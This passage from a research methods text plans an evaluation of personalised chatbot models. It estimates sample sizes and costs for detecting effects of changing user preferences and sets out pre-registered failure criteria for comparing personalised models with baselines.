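The HorizonBench panel gives a rough idea of how many people that means. Its 160 participants produced about 82 events that appeared to change preferences, or about one for every two people. Suppose each event changes three preferences and the test asks two questions about each preference, for a total of six questions per event. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them raises the number of questions needed by a quarter.

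| Difference to detect | Questions about changed preferences | Changing events | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points between changed and unchanged preferences | 1,900 | 310 | 610 |
| 10-point interaction with being new | 1,900 | 310 | 610 |
| 5-point interaction with being new | 7,500 | 1,250 | 2,440 |

A panel of the original size could reliably detect only a difference of about ten points between changed and unchanged preferences.

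These numbers are right only if every apparent change is real, but random error alone could have produced a similar share of changing events in that panel. If half the apparent changes were noise, a true five-point gap would look like 2.5 points, and detecting it would take four times as many people. Confirming each change two weeks later would take only twice as many, because half the events would be discarded. The panel would then need about 1,220 people for the simple comparison and 4,880 for the five-point interaction.

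Some of this increase is avoidable. Unchanged preferences are much more common than changed ones, and if the test includes six unchanged preferences for every changed one, it needs about 40% fewer changed ones than the table assumes. That would more than make up for a quarter of the participants dropping out. The researchers could also recruit people who are about to start a course or a new job, though the results would then describe people in transition rather than users in general.

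Each participant would spend about five hours on the study. At an assumed $15 an hour, paying 1,220 people would cost about $90,000 and paying 4,880 would cost about $370,000, before staff and computing. The biggest uncertainty is how often preferences change, because preferences about a chatbot's answers may change less often than the everyday tastes in the HorizonBench panel. A pilot with a few hundred people could measure that rate before the full study.

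### What would count as failure

The researchers should set the criteria before they see any results, because four groups and several baselines offer many ways to find a favourable comparison.

The test for new users uses only questions about unchanged preferences, so that the effect of being new isn't confused with the effect of having changed. The developer has to choose the smallest lead over the non-personalised baseline that would justify personalising. Two points would be reasonable, given that the best methods on PRISM led by between one and one and a half. The personalised model fails if the whole 95% interval for its lead is below two points. If 610 unseen people each answered about 20 of these questions, and the personalised model and the baseline disagreed on a fifth of them, the interval would extend about 1.1 points either way. A measured lead of 0.5 points would therefore be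 a failure, while a lead of 1.5 would be inconclusive.

For changed preferences, the clearest failure is to do worse than the baseline, since the user would then be better off if the system knew nothing about them. A model that beats the baseline but not its own frozen profile has also failed to update, even though its old information still helps. A model can also fail by revising preferences that haven't changed. If it spoils more unchanged preferences than it corrects changed ones, given how common each kind is among the participants, its updates leave users as a group worse off.

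The model fails the joint test if its score drops at least five points more for unseen users than for seen users when preferences change, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. If the interval includes both zero and five points, the panel was too small, and the researchers should report the result as inconclusive, not as a pass. A model can pass both simpler tests and still fail the joint test, because it may do well with new users whose preferences are stable and with known users whose preferences have changed, but poorly with new users whose preferences have changed. If another participant's profile works as well as the user's own, the test hasn't shown that the model personalises, even if it beats the baseline.
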